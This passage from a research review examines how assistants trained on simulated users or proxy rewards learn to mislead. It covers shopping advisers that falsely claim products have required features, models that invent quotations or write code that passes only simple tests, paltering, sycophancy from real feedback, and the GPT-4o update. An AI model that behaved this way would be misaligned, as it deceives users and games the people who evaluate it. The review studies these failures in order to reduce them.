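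Yu and colleagues offer two remedies. In Verbalized Sampling, the simulator describes a range of possible replies and how likely each is, then draws one, so less typical users appear more often. If this brought the share of sentimental donors down to 40%, the story would succeed only 42% of the time and the plain account would succeed more often. Co-Training replaces the single simulator with a population of simulators that train alongside the assistant. A trick that works on one simulator may fail on the others, and all of them keep changing as they train.

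The researchers tested both remedies on Persuasion for Good, the customer-service test τ²-bench and a third test, CooperBench. Compared with training on a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling improved success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9%, and Co-Training by up to 14%. The researchers report a similar gain in a study with real users. Their abstract combines the tasks into one overall result for people, so it does not show whether anyone donated more. A gain with real users on the charity task would be direct evidence that variety in training helps persuasion carry over to people.

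In work on older kinds of dialogue system, Liu, Jiang and colleagues warned in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* that a system tailored to one simulator may serve people poorly because people behave differently from one another. They proposed training with several simulators. One difficulty they identified was deciding which simulator to train with next.

Variety alone is probably not enough, because simulated users can differ from one another without resembling real people. Suh and colleagues used persona instructions to give their role-playing simulator a range of temperaments. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still beat the one trained with personas in 58.5% of comparisons.

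### Errors that build up over a conversation

A simulated user's mistakes may matter more in long conversations. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give the example of an assistant that proposes a bad edit to a document. A real user would reject it and ask for another, while an over-agreeable simulated user accepts it and compliments the assistant. The assistant learns that bad edits are welcome. It also gets no practice at responding when a user rejects an edit, because the rest of the conversation builds on the bad one.

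To put a limit on the damage, the researchers let δ measure the mismatch at each turn. It is 0 if real and simulated users would respond to the same conversation with the same probabilities, and 2 if their possible responses never overlap. A mismatch at one turn can change the conversation at every turn after it. Over *H* turns, with no single reward larger than *R*<sub>max</sub>, the average total scores that one assistant earns from real and simulated users satisfy

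$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H - i)\,\delta_i$$

An early mismatch gets a larger weight because more of the conversation follows it. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum over *H* turns is δ*H*(*H* + 1)/2, so going from five turns to ten raises the limit from 15δ to 55δ.

This is the worst case, and real conversations may not come close to it, since a person who has been misunderstood can repeat the question. Some of the growth occurs because longer conversations have more rewards to add up. If the assistant instead receives a single score at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

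In those experiments, training with a simulator that was merely instructed to act as a user lowered the assistant's score for document editing from 32.2 to 26.1, although its accuracy in maths conversations rose from 82.3% to 89.3%. With a fine-tuned simulator, both rose, to 34.6 and 91.5%. The team presents this as the benefit of copying human behaviour, but the conversations used for fine-tuning came from a larger language model playing the user. The results show that the choice of simulator can make training counterproductive, but not that a more human simulator would solve the problem.

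Suh and colleagues have better evidence that the mismatch grows over a conversation. They used the fine-tuned simulator to test both the assistant trained with it and the one trained on role-play with real openings. Both did worse in longer conversations, but the one trained on role-play declined much more steeply. When they were tested with the role-playing user, which asked tidy and cooperative follow-up questions, the gap between them stayed about the same. In the human trial, too, the advantage of training with the fine-tuned simulator tended to grow as the conversation went on, though the estimates for individual turns are imprecise.

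If a simulator's errors compound over a conversation, slow manipulation is the least likely to carry over to people. Winning someone's trust over dozens of messages before exploiting it is an example, because each step depends on how the person took the last one. A false booking confirmation is less exposed to this problem because it needs only one message. Most of Williams and colleagues' simulated users also saw only one or two replies, so compounding errors give little reason to doubt those results. El and Zou's single-message sales pitches fit this pattern, since they worked about as well on people as in simulation.

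### Why manipulation might fail with people

Manipulation can overfit to a simulator like any other skill. If an assistant has learned which phrases make one model agree, people may find the same phrases odd or irritating. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) argues that if simulated customers don't resist pressure, training a sales assistant on them will reward pressure tactics that real customers ignore or punish.

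Averages can hide a failure to transfer. *DiPS* (2026) compared three methods of persuading residents to evacuate, first on simulated residents and then on people playing the same characters. The overall rate of agreement was similar in both settings. But the two simpler methods easily convinced the simulated versions of two characters, Bob and Mary, while the people playing them were much easier for the third method to convince. The participants were acting and faced no danger, so real residents might respond differently from both groups.

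This matters for an assistant that singles out vulnerable users. A simulation might predict fairly accurately how many people would give in, while the assistant trained on it learns the wrong approach for each of them. The assistant would then still try to manipulate real people, but with much less effect, though an approach meant for one kind of person could happen to work on another.

### Why better simulators might make manipulation transfer

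The remedies for overfitting to a simulator could also help manipulation transfer to people. Realistic messages, varied users and practice with awkward users all help an assistant learn skills that work beyond the simulator it trained with, and nothing in these methods separates honest skills from manipulative ones. This is an inference, since none of these studies trained an assistant to manipulate realistic simulated users and then tested it on people.

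The charity example shows how this could happen if the plain account of the charity's work is replaced with a lie, that a wealthy donor will match every gift, and the lie also gets a donation from half of all people. With the collapsed simulator, the assistant learns the sentimental story, which mostly fails outside the simulation because it depends on one kind of donor. With a more varied simulator, the assistant learns the lie, which nearly anyone might believe and which works at the same rate on real people.

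Fine-tuned simulators could also make targeting more likely to transfer to real people. Real people may never give the signs that marked Williams and colleagues' gameable users, but a simulator trained on real messages might reproduce the way lonely or dependent people write. If it also rewarded harmful replies, the assistant could learn cues that identify such people outside the simulation.

In Phan and colleagues' most effective training method, MIMESIS produces a private thought along with its next message after each reply. A coach model reads both and writes a note on how the assistant could have served the user better. Training then favours the words that the note would have made the assistant more likely to choose. This raised the average score with unfamiliar simulators from 29.5 to 31.1. The finished assistant sees only the conversation, but it has practised anticipating what users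 leave unsaid. This is valuable in a helpful assistant, but if the reward were a sale or a high rating, the same practice could teach it to anticipate doubts and talk users out of them.

Some researchers are building more lifelike simulated targets for persuasion. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes simulated people who resist for different psychological reasons, such as a threat to their identity or resentment at being pushed. The persuader earns reward for shifting their beliefs during the conversation as well as for the final outcome. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore (2026) built a simulated target that scored 81 for human-likeness, close to the human reference of 80, while ordinary prompted models scored 64. Moore's framework is for studying persuasion, but a developer could presumably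 train a persuader against such a target.

More realistic simulated users could also discourage manipulation. Simulated customers who walk away when the assistant pushes them would teach it to stop pushing, and a simulated traveller who asks for a booking reference would make it less rewarding for the assistant to falsely confirm a booking. Training with such users would probably remove manipulation that people notice and resent, but have much less effect on manipulation they never discover.

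## Human trials of models that learned to mislead a stand-in for people

Two research teams have trained models that learned to mislead an automatic stand-in for people, then tested the models' replies on real people. The stand-in was a simulated shopper in one study and a program that scored answers or code in the other. The replies misled people too, but only about facts they could not see or had no time to check.

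### An adviser that learned from first impressions

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an adviser that customers rated before finding out how its advice turned out. The adviser was a small Llama model that helped customers choose among three products, such as televisions or dishwashers. It could see a table of prices and features, which marked each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer could not see the features.

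Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, played a customer with one absolute requirement, such as a television that plays 3D films, and often a preference for the cheapest product that met it. The model consulted the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, and judged which store had served it better. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons, used 10,000 for training, and kept the rest for validation.

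One of their training methods was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a relative of KTO that learns from pairs of replies. Let *r*<sub>w</sub> measure how much more likely the preferred reply has become than it was under the reference model, as in KTO, and let *r*<sub>l</sub> measure the same for the rejected reply. DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(r_w - r_l)\big)$$

so it widens the gap between the two, whatever the reason for the preference. The other method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), first trains a reward model on the comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF.

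Nothing in the simulated customer's instructions favoured dishonesty. The criteria for its satisfaction rating reserved the top mark for clear and accurate information. But the customer could not check accuracy, so a false claim that a cheap product had the right feature looked like excellent service. Because the instructions did not favour dishonesty, the study is less vulnerable to the main objection to the therapy-talk experiment, where the researchers wrote approval of harmful behaviour into the instructions.

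### What a purchase is worth

To measure whether the advice helped, the researchers gave each purchase a true utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the product is suitable} \end{cases}$$

In one of their examples, a simulated customer wanted a television that plays 3D films. Televisions A ($1,807) and B ($1,475) could do this, and the table did not specify whether C ($953) could. If C turns out not to play 3D films, the possible choices have these values:

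| Choice | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buy A | 1,475 ÷ 1,807 = 0.82 |
| Buy B | 1,475 ÷ 1,475 = 1 |
| Buy C | −1 |
| Buy nothing | 0 |

The adviser trained on immediate feedback said that all three televisions could play 3D films and that C was the cheapest, so the customer bought C. Another adviser, trained on feedback that customers gave after learning about their purchase, said that C's 3D capability was unspecified and recommended B.

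When the researchers used PPO to train Llama-2-7B as a shopping adviser on immediate feedback, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. At least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought an unsuitable product, because only those purchases have negative utility. With DPO instead of PPO, true utility was −0.51. Hindsight feedback raised it to 0.18 with either method. The pattern was the same when the adviser recommended restaurants or online courses.

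### Why hindsight changes what the adviser learns

An immediate rating depends partly on what the customer expects to happen, and the adviser can change those expectations. Let *z* be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, *b*(*s* | *z*) the probability that the customer gives to each possible state of the world *s*, and *P*(*s*) the probability from a model that has not seen the conversation. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback track different averages:

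$$\text{Immediate: } \sum_s b(s \mid z)\,U(s) \qquad \text{Hindsight: } \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Suppose the adviser leaves a customer 90% sure that television C plays 3D films. The customer then expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. If C can't play them, the actual utility is −1. A false claim can change *b* but not *P*, so the adviser gains nothing by lying about the product once the customer has seen the outcome.

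Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate the outcomes, and the simulation did not need to be very accurate. PPO training still produced a positive utility of 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter adviser's own model simulated them. An inaccurate simulation adds errors, but the adviser can't make those errors more favourable through what it tells the customer.

Hindsight works only for outcomes that the customer sees. In one reported failure, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 models both had them, but the adviser trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought that one, for a utility of 0.81. Its racks were adjustable, so learning this would give the customer no reason to lower the rating. In most of the experiments, customers learned only about the product they had bought, so the adviser could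 still mislead them about the others.

Harm that appears late is also a problem. The researchers assume that each step into the future counts for less than the one before by a factor γ, and that the reward at any step varies within a range *R*. If customers give their feedback after *N* steps, the difference in value between two advisers can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

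With γ at 0.9, the limit is 9*R* for immediate feedback and about 1.1*R* for feedback after 20 steps. A missing feature on a television shows up within a day, so an early hindsight rating can catch it, but such a rating could miss the harm from a gambling habit, which may take years to appear.

### Two hundred people go shopping

For the human trial, the researchers used two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. One had learned from immediate feedback and the other from hindsight feedback. They recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies, and drew ten shopping scenarios at random from their test set. In each scenario, ten people used one adviser and ten used the other. Nobody took part twice. The trial ran as follows:

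1. The participant saw three products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution.
2. The participant could ask about the feature, ask about the price, or decide. The adviser's answers had been generated beforehand.
3. After a second chance to ask, the participant bought a product or left, then rated the service from 1 to 5.
4. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

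The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two advisers about equally until they found out what they had bought. The 0.05 difference in immediate ratings could easily be chance, since the spread of the ratings gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.3. After they found out, the rating of the adviser trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while the other adviser's barely changed. An average utility of −0.16 means that people would have done better, on average, to buy nothing.

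The figures for true utility show roughly how many people bought the wrong thing. Let *s* be the share of people who bought a suitable product and *f* the share who bought an unsuitable one. The utilities had a standard deviation of 0.87 with the adviser trained on immediate feedback. If every suitable purchase was also the cheapest available, then

$$s - f = -0.16, \qquad s + f = 0.87^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.78$$

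The second equation holds because every purchase then has a squared utility of 1. Solving the two equations gives *f* ≈ 0.47, and allowing for people who overpaid raises *f* to at most 0.52. So about half of the people who used this adviser bought a product that did not meet their requirement. The same calculation gives between 6% and 15% for the hindsight adviser.

People who gave the hindsight adviser higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases. The researchers found no significant relationship between immediate ratings and purchase quality for the other adviser, so a company could not have used that adviser's ratings to tell which customers it had served badly.

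These differences are too large to be due to chance among the participants, but ten scenarios are a small sample of possible purchases. The participants also had no money at stake and had not chosen the requirement themselves. The fixed menu probably made them easier to mislead, because they couldn't ask whether the adviser was sure or look up the product elsewhere. They also couldn't write anything the adviser had to respond to, so the trial shows how the adviser's false claims affect people, but not whether it would make such claims in an ordinary conversation.

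### The missing untrained adviser

The reported comparison does not include an adviser from before the training, so the gap in utility between the two advisers could come from immediate feedback making one worse, hindsight feedback making the other better, or both.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) partly filled this gap. The title uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The researchers tested models from the shopping experiments in 3,600 scenarios, controlling what the adviser knew about the cheapest product. A language model then judged whether the adviser had claimed the product had the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B made that claim before and after training for immediate satisfaction.

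| What the adviser knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The untrained model made false or unsupported claims fairly often, but the training made them several times as common. The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities of the answers as a measure of belief. They concluded that the trained model had not become much more confused about which features a product had, but that its claims no longer depended on that information.

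Training also increased paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The researchers estimated that paltering reduced a customer's utility by 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. These estimates are less certain than the count of false claims because they depend on a language model's labels for misleading language. People who applied such labels agreed with one another only slightly, although the model's labels usually matched the majority's.

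This is strong evidence that immediate feedback made the adviser less honest. But no one tested the untrained adviser on human shoppers, so we can only estimate how much of their loss came from the training. It was probably a large part, because the untrained adviser made far fewer false claims and so would have given people much less reason to buy the wrong product.

### Did the simulated shopper judge like a person?

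Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in a separate study. They took ten scenarios from the training set and had 30 people use both stores' chatbots in each one, decide what to buy, and choose the store they preferred. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority in all ten scenarios, and its purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time.

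The agreement is encouraging but imprecise, since ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%. Majority voting also hides disagreement, because a 16-to-14 split counts as a match just as a unanimous choice does. The researchers do not report how many comparisons set a false claim against an honest answer, the kind of choice that matters most here.

A simulated rater can also rank two stores correctly while rating both too highly. In *Machine Bullshit*, the automatic evaluator gave the top mark to more than 80% of replies after training, which implies an average of at least 4.2 out of 5. People gave the adviser trained on immediate feedback an average of 3.74. The two figures may come from different versions of the adviser, but the difference fits the finding that simulated users rate too generously.

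### An earlier test with readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues had already tested whether the behavior a model learns from a proxy misleads people. Their proxy only scored the model's work and did not converse with it.

They used two tasks. In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The researchers trained the models with PPO against three proxy rewards:

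- **Specific reading judge.** This reward model learned from people's evaluations of similar answers and arguments.
- **General reading judge.** This one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one.
- **Simple program tests.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests of their own.

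The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. Readers had the passage and three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Proxy reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
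|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reading judge | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| General reading judge | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. With the specific reading judge, readers ended up doing worse than chance. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every case, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. People didn't put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

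People could describe some of what had fooled them. The original reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained model invented convincing quotations and statistics and argued consistently for one answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so people relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One such program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the full collection.

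The programming result is the most informative about transfer from a proxy to people. The evaluators wrote their tests after training had finished, so the model could not have learned to pass those particular tests. It had learned to pass simple tests in general, and this misled people because they, like the proxy, relied on simple tests. Human judgements correlated at 0.59 with the proxy's scores, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people, but at only 0.49 with true correctness.

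As a check, the researchers also trained models directly on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the proxies. This suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the training

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard version of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Carroll had also worked on the experiments with gameable users. The three agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they object that this experiment made honesty nearly impossible.

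While trying to build on the study, they noticed that their reading models almost always chose the same letter, either A or B, whatever the question. They found the cause in the code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, or word fragments, although the average passage has about 5,000. GPT-4o estimated that more than 86% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model being trained therefore usually had to guess, and the reward models, which saw none of the passage, could reward only how convincing the guess sounded.

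Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reading judge. They gave the model and the judge the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

Another run used the new model and prompts but withheld the text again, so the model saw only the start of each passage and the judge saw none of it. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern, in which accuracy fell as reward rose, did not recur. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain that pattern, which also depended on the model or prompts. The model may still have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, but nobody showed its arguments to people.

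In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of its effect on people.

The original team replied that the flaws in the rewards were intentional. They had withheld the passage from the judge to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and they said cutting off text is common in training software. They also said they had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

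The reply is reasonable about the judge but weaker about the model. A judge who can't check the source is realistic, as were the simulated travellers who couldn't see that a booking had failed. But it is unrealistic for a competent developer to train an assistant to answer questions about a text it has mostly not received. The original paper also did not mention the missing text, so its readers could not take it into account.

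The reading results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. They are still good evidence about how people respond to misleading arguments, because the dispute does not affect what the 35 readers did. The readers approved more wrong answers when the arguments came from a model that had learned to convince a judge with no access to the passage, even though they had the passage themselves. They had three minutes to read a passage that would take about fifteen at an ordinary reading speed.

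### What carried over to people

The two studies have complementary strengths.

| | Shopping | Reading and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in during training | A simulated customer | Two reward models and a pair of simple tests |
| What people could not check | Hidden product features | A long passage or complex code, in limited time |
| Comparison | Two trained advisers | The same model before and after training |
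| Ratings after the outcome | Yes | No |
| Reward for judging well | None | Higher pay |
| Main effect on people | Worse purchases | More approval of wrong work |

Both studies strongly support the view that the effect transfers to real people. The misleading replies changed people's choices in the shopping trial and their beliefs in the reading and programming trial, even though people in the latter earned more for being right. The replies relied on missing information or on habits such as trusting simple tests, which people share with the stand-in, rather than on quirks of the stand-in. A false booking confirmation works in the same way, so these trials are evidence that real travellers would believe one, at least until they tried to check in.

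The trials provide much less evidence about the other behaviour that models have learned from simulated users. Neither tested whether a model can pick out vulnerable people. Wen and colleagues removed recruits who blindly agreed with the model during practice, the people who most resemble gameable users. The tasks involved products, passages and code, so the models had little opportunity to exploit loneliness, guilt or fear. The shoppers typically finished in about five minutes, too short a time for trust or dependence to develop.

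There is modest evidence that the behaviour transfers. The models continued to mislead on products, questions and problems that they had not seen in training, but people only read their output and never messaged them. When Liang and colleagues tried their trained models in 2,400 scenarios with 100 other kinds of assistant, misleading language became about 8% to 10% more frequent, a much smaller change than in shopping scenarios, the kind used in training.

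Whether the incentive to mislead transfers to real people depends on what else the model could do to earn approval. Readers and programmers approved the trained models' work more often than the original models' work, so their feedback would have favoured the trained models' behaviour. But when Chandna and colleagues gave the model the whole passage, it could also raise its reward by becoming more accurate, and it learned to do so. A model is most likely to learn to mislead people when the truth is unavailable or unwelcome, such as when no cheap television has the feature a buyer wants.

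The shopping trial also shows that when people give their ratings can affect which adviser they favour. They rated the two advisers almost equally at first, so a developer relying on those ratings would have had almost no reason to prefer either one. In hindsight, they rated the more honest adviser more than a point higher.

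## What real people's feedback rewards and how manipulation affects them

The people in the shopping trial rated an adviser, but the adviser never learned from their ratings. Whether real feedback would teach a model to manipulate depends on what people reward when their ratings are used in training. Evidence from a controlled experiment, two live products and a large set of rated conversations shows a clear incentive for sycophancy and a much less certain one for manipulation. Separate experiments measured how people are affected when a model tries to manipulate them.

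### Models trained on real ratings

In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbot replies for a public dataset called PRISM. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained models on those ratings, then invited the raters back two years later to try those models. The 530 people who returned came from 52 countries.

Each of them compared four models without knowing which was which. All four were versions of Meta's Llama.

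| Model | How the researchers made it | Favourite after one reply | Final rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, unchanged | 22.0% | |
| Prompted | Llama with a description of the participant in its instructions | 17.7% | 3.6 points lower |
| Pooled | The generic model, trained with DPO on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 4.3 points higher |
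| Personalised | The same, with a learned code for each participant | 31.8% | 5.8 points higher |

Participants made this comparison four times, once on any topic they liked and once each on their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they sent one opening message to all four models and picked the best reply. They then talked with all four for at least two minutes and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

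People preferred both models trained on ratings to the generic model and said they would pay 33 to 43 cents a week more for them. Adapting to each individual added only about 1.5 points to the rating.

To find out what the training had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies from 1 to 10 on four traits. Two of the traits were sycophancy, which meant excessive agreement, unearned flattery and avoiding disagreement, and relationship-seeking, which meant acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences. The researchers then estimated how much each trait raised a conversation's rating, with the other traits and reply length held constant.

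| Trait | Change after training on ratings | Rating points for each extra point of the trait | Implied gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear effect | About 0 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. The trained models led the two untrained ones by about 6.9 points on average, so sycophancy would account for roughly a sixth of their lead. This estimate is rough because the traits were not varied at random, and someone who is enjoying a conversation may draw more agreeable replies from the model. The trained models also wrote longer first replies, and the odds that a participant would pick a reply rose by a factor of 1.57 with each additional 100 characters.

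Feedback from real people gives models an incentive to be sycophantic, which no experiment with simulated users could have shown. People rated replies, training on their ratings made a model more sycophantic, and many of the same people then rated the more sycophantic conversations higher.

But the change was only half a point on a ten-point scale, much milder than praising Stalin or calling the theft of medication clever. One possible reason is that Kirk and colleagues trained their models once, on ratings of replies that other models had written in 2023. Williams and colleagues' assistant learned from ratings of its own replies over many rounds, so small shifts could build up. Most of the PRISM raters also had no reason to reward encouragement to steal.

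All the ratings were immediate, and nobody checked whether a participant who had asked for advice on stress was better off a month later. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra sycophancy harmed anyone, and sycophancy would have to cause harm to count as manipulation.

The researchers also recorded which model each person talked to first and how much they wrote to it. These measures of engagement matched the person's stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time, so a developer who trained on engagement would reward somewhat different behaviour than one who trained on stated preferences.

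### The same experiment with GPT-4o as the participants

Kirk and colleagues also ran a simulated copy of the experiment. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile, which included demographic details, a description of their values and a statement of how they wanted AI to behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

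Both versions came close to the overall human ranking of the four models. Their popularity estimates correlated with the human estimates at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. However, a high correlation is fairly easy to reach with only four models, and the version that read the real conversations put the top two in the wrong order.

Individual judgements were another matter. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs, and if two rankings put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, then

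$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

The rank correlation τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. Two rankings with a correlation of τ agree on a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs. As an upper limit, the researchers used each participant's self-consistency, which they measured by comparing the participant's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same session.

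| Compared with the participant's ranking | Same favourite | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | About 56% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | About 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | About 79% |

GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing when it had to hold the conversations itself, as simulated users do in training. An assistant trained on such users could learn what people like on average, but if it learned which individuals want flattery, it would often be wrong about the real people behind the profiles.

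The simulated participants rewarded sycophancy about as much as the real ones did, so that part of the incentive was not an artefact of the simulation. Relationship-seeking made real people more likely to rank a model first, but it had no such effect on the simulated participants who held their own conversations. Training on them would have understated the incentive to act like a friend, which is probably the trait most relevant to lonely users. They also had a strong position bias that real people lacked. They ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2% of the time, while for real people every position was between 23% and 29%.

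The conversations also differed, as in the other comparisons of simulated and real users. The simulated participants flattered the assistant, which real people almost never did, and they volunteered more about their beliefs and experiences. They also avoided subjects such as abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and their conversations about emotional wellbeing resembled one another far more than real people's did.

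The models' replies, in turn, scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy with simulated participants than with real ones, nearly as large a difference as training on human ratings had made. A developer who measured sycophancy only in simulation could easily mistake the effect of simulated participants for the effect of training.

In the human conversations, users and the model each made the other slightly more sycophantic. When a user became one point more sycophantic, the model's next reply was about 0.15 points more sycophantic, and a one-point rise in the model's sycophancy raised that of the user's next message by about 0.06 points. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. Simulation may therefore hide this feedback between people and chatbots. The effect was weak in these short conversations, since a rise in the model's sycophancy would return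 through the user at less than 1% of its original size.

GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and the researchers used simple instructions, so a better simulator might have predicted individuals more accurately.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

The best-known case of feedback training going wrong in a live product is the update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, and according to OpenAI it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

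OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On 2 May, it explained more fully that the GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

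OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes, including the buttons, had each looked beneficial but might have contributed to sycophancy in combination. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made the effects worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

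An invented example shows why it is hard to assign blame. Suppose a flattering reply loses 2 points on the primary signal, and three changes to the training add 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 points for flattery. Any one or two of the changes would still leave flattery with a penalty of at least 0.5 points. With all three, flattery gains 0.1 points and the model learns it. Tests of each change alone would find nothing wrong, yet removing any of the three would fix the problem. The thumbs-up data and the other two changes would therefore each be a cause of the failure.

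To separate the causes, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes and compare the results. Its posts report no such comparison. They also say that the company ordinarily uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to shape its models, so earlier versions had probably learned from it in some form without the same result.

The decision to release the update is better evidence about incentives than the training is. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off before launch, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. So even apart from the new reward signal, immediate approval from real people favoured the more sycophantic model by helping decide which model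 to release.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which describes the assistant trained on heart emojis, offers a cleaner comparison. The developers trained three versions, giving predicted hearts no weight in the first and different weights in the other two. They randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million messages for each. The more weight hearts had in training, the more hearts real users gave. But the version with the most weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily.

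The likely explanation is that people leave hearts when they say goodbye, much as users of another chatbot tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. If so, the assistant had learned to prompt goodbyes because people tend to give approval then. This is fairly harmless, but it is still feedback gaming learned from real people in a live product.

### How people rated conversations with Claude

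PRISM-X and the two products show that real feedback rewards sycophancy. The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to harm. The 1.5 million conversations in its main sample came from one week in December 2025, and the researchers searched them for three ways in which a chatbot could leave people less in charge of their own lives:

- It could distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is following them.
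- It could replace someone's moral judgement, for example by declaring that their partner is toxic and that they must leave.
- It could take over someone's actions, for example by scripting every message they send to a person they are dating.

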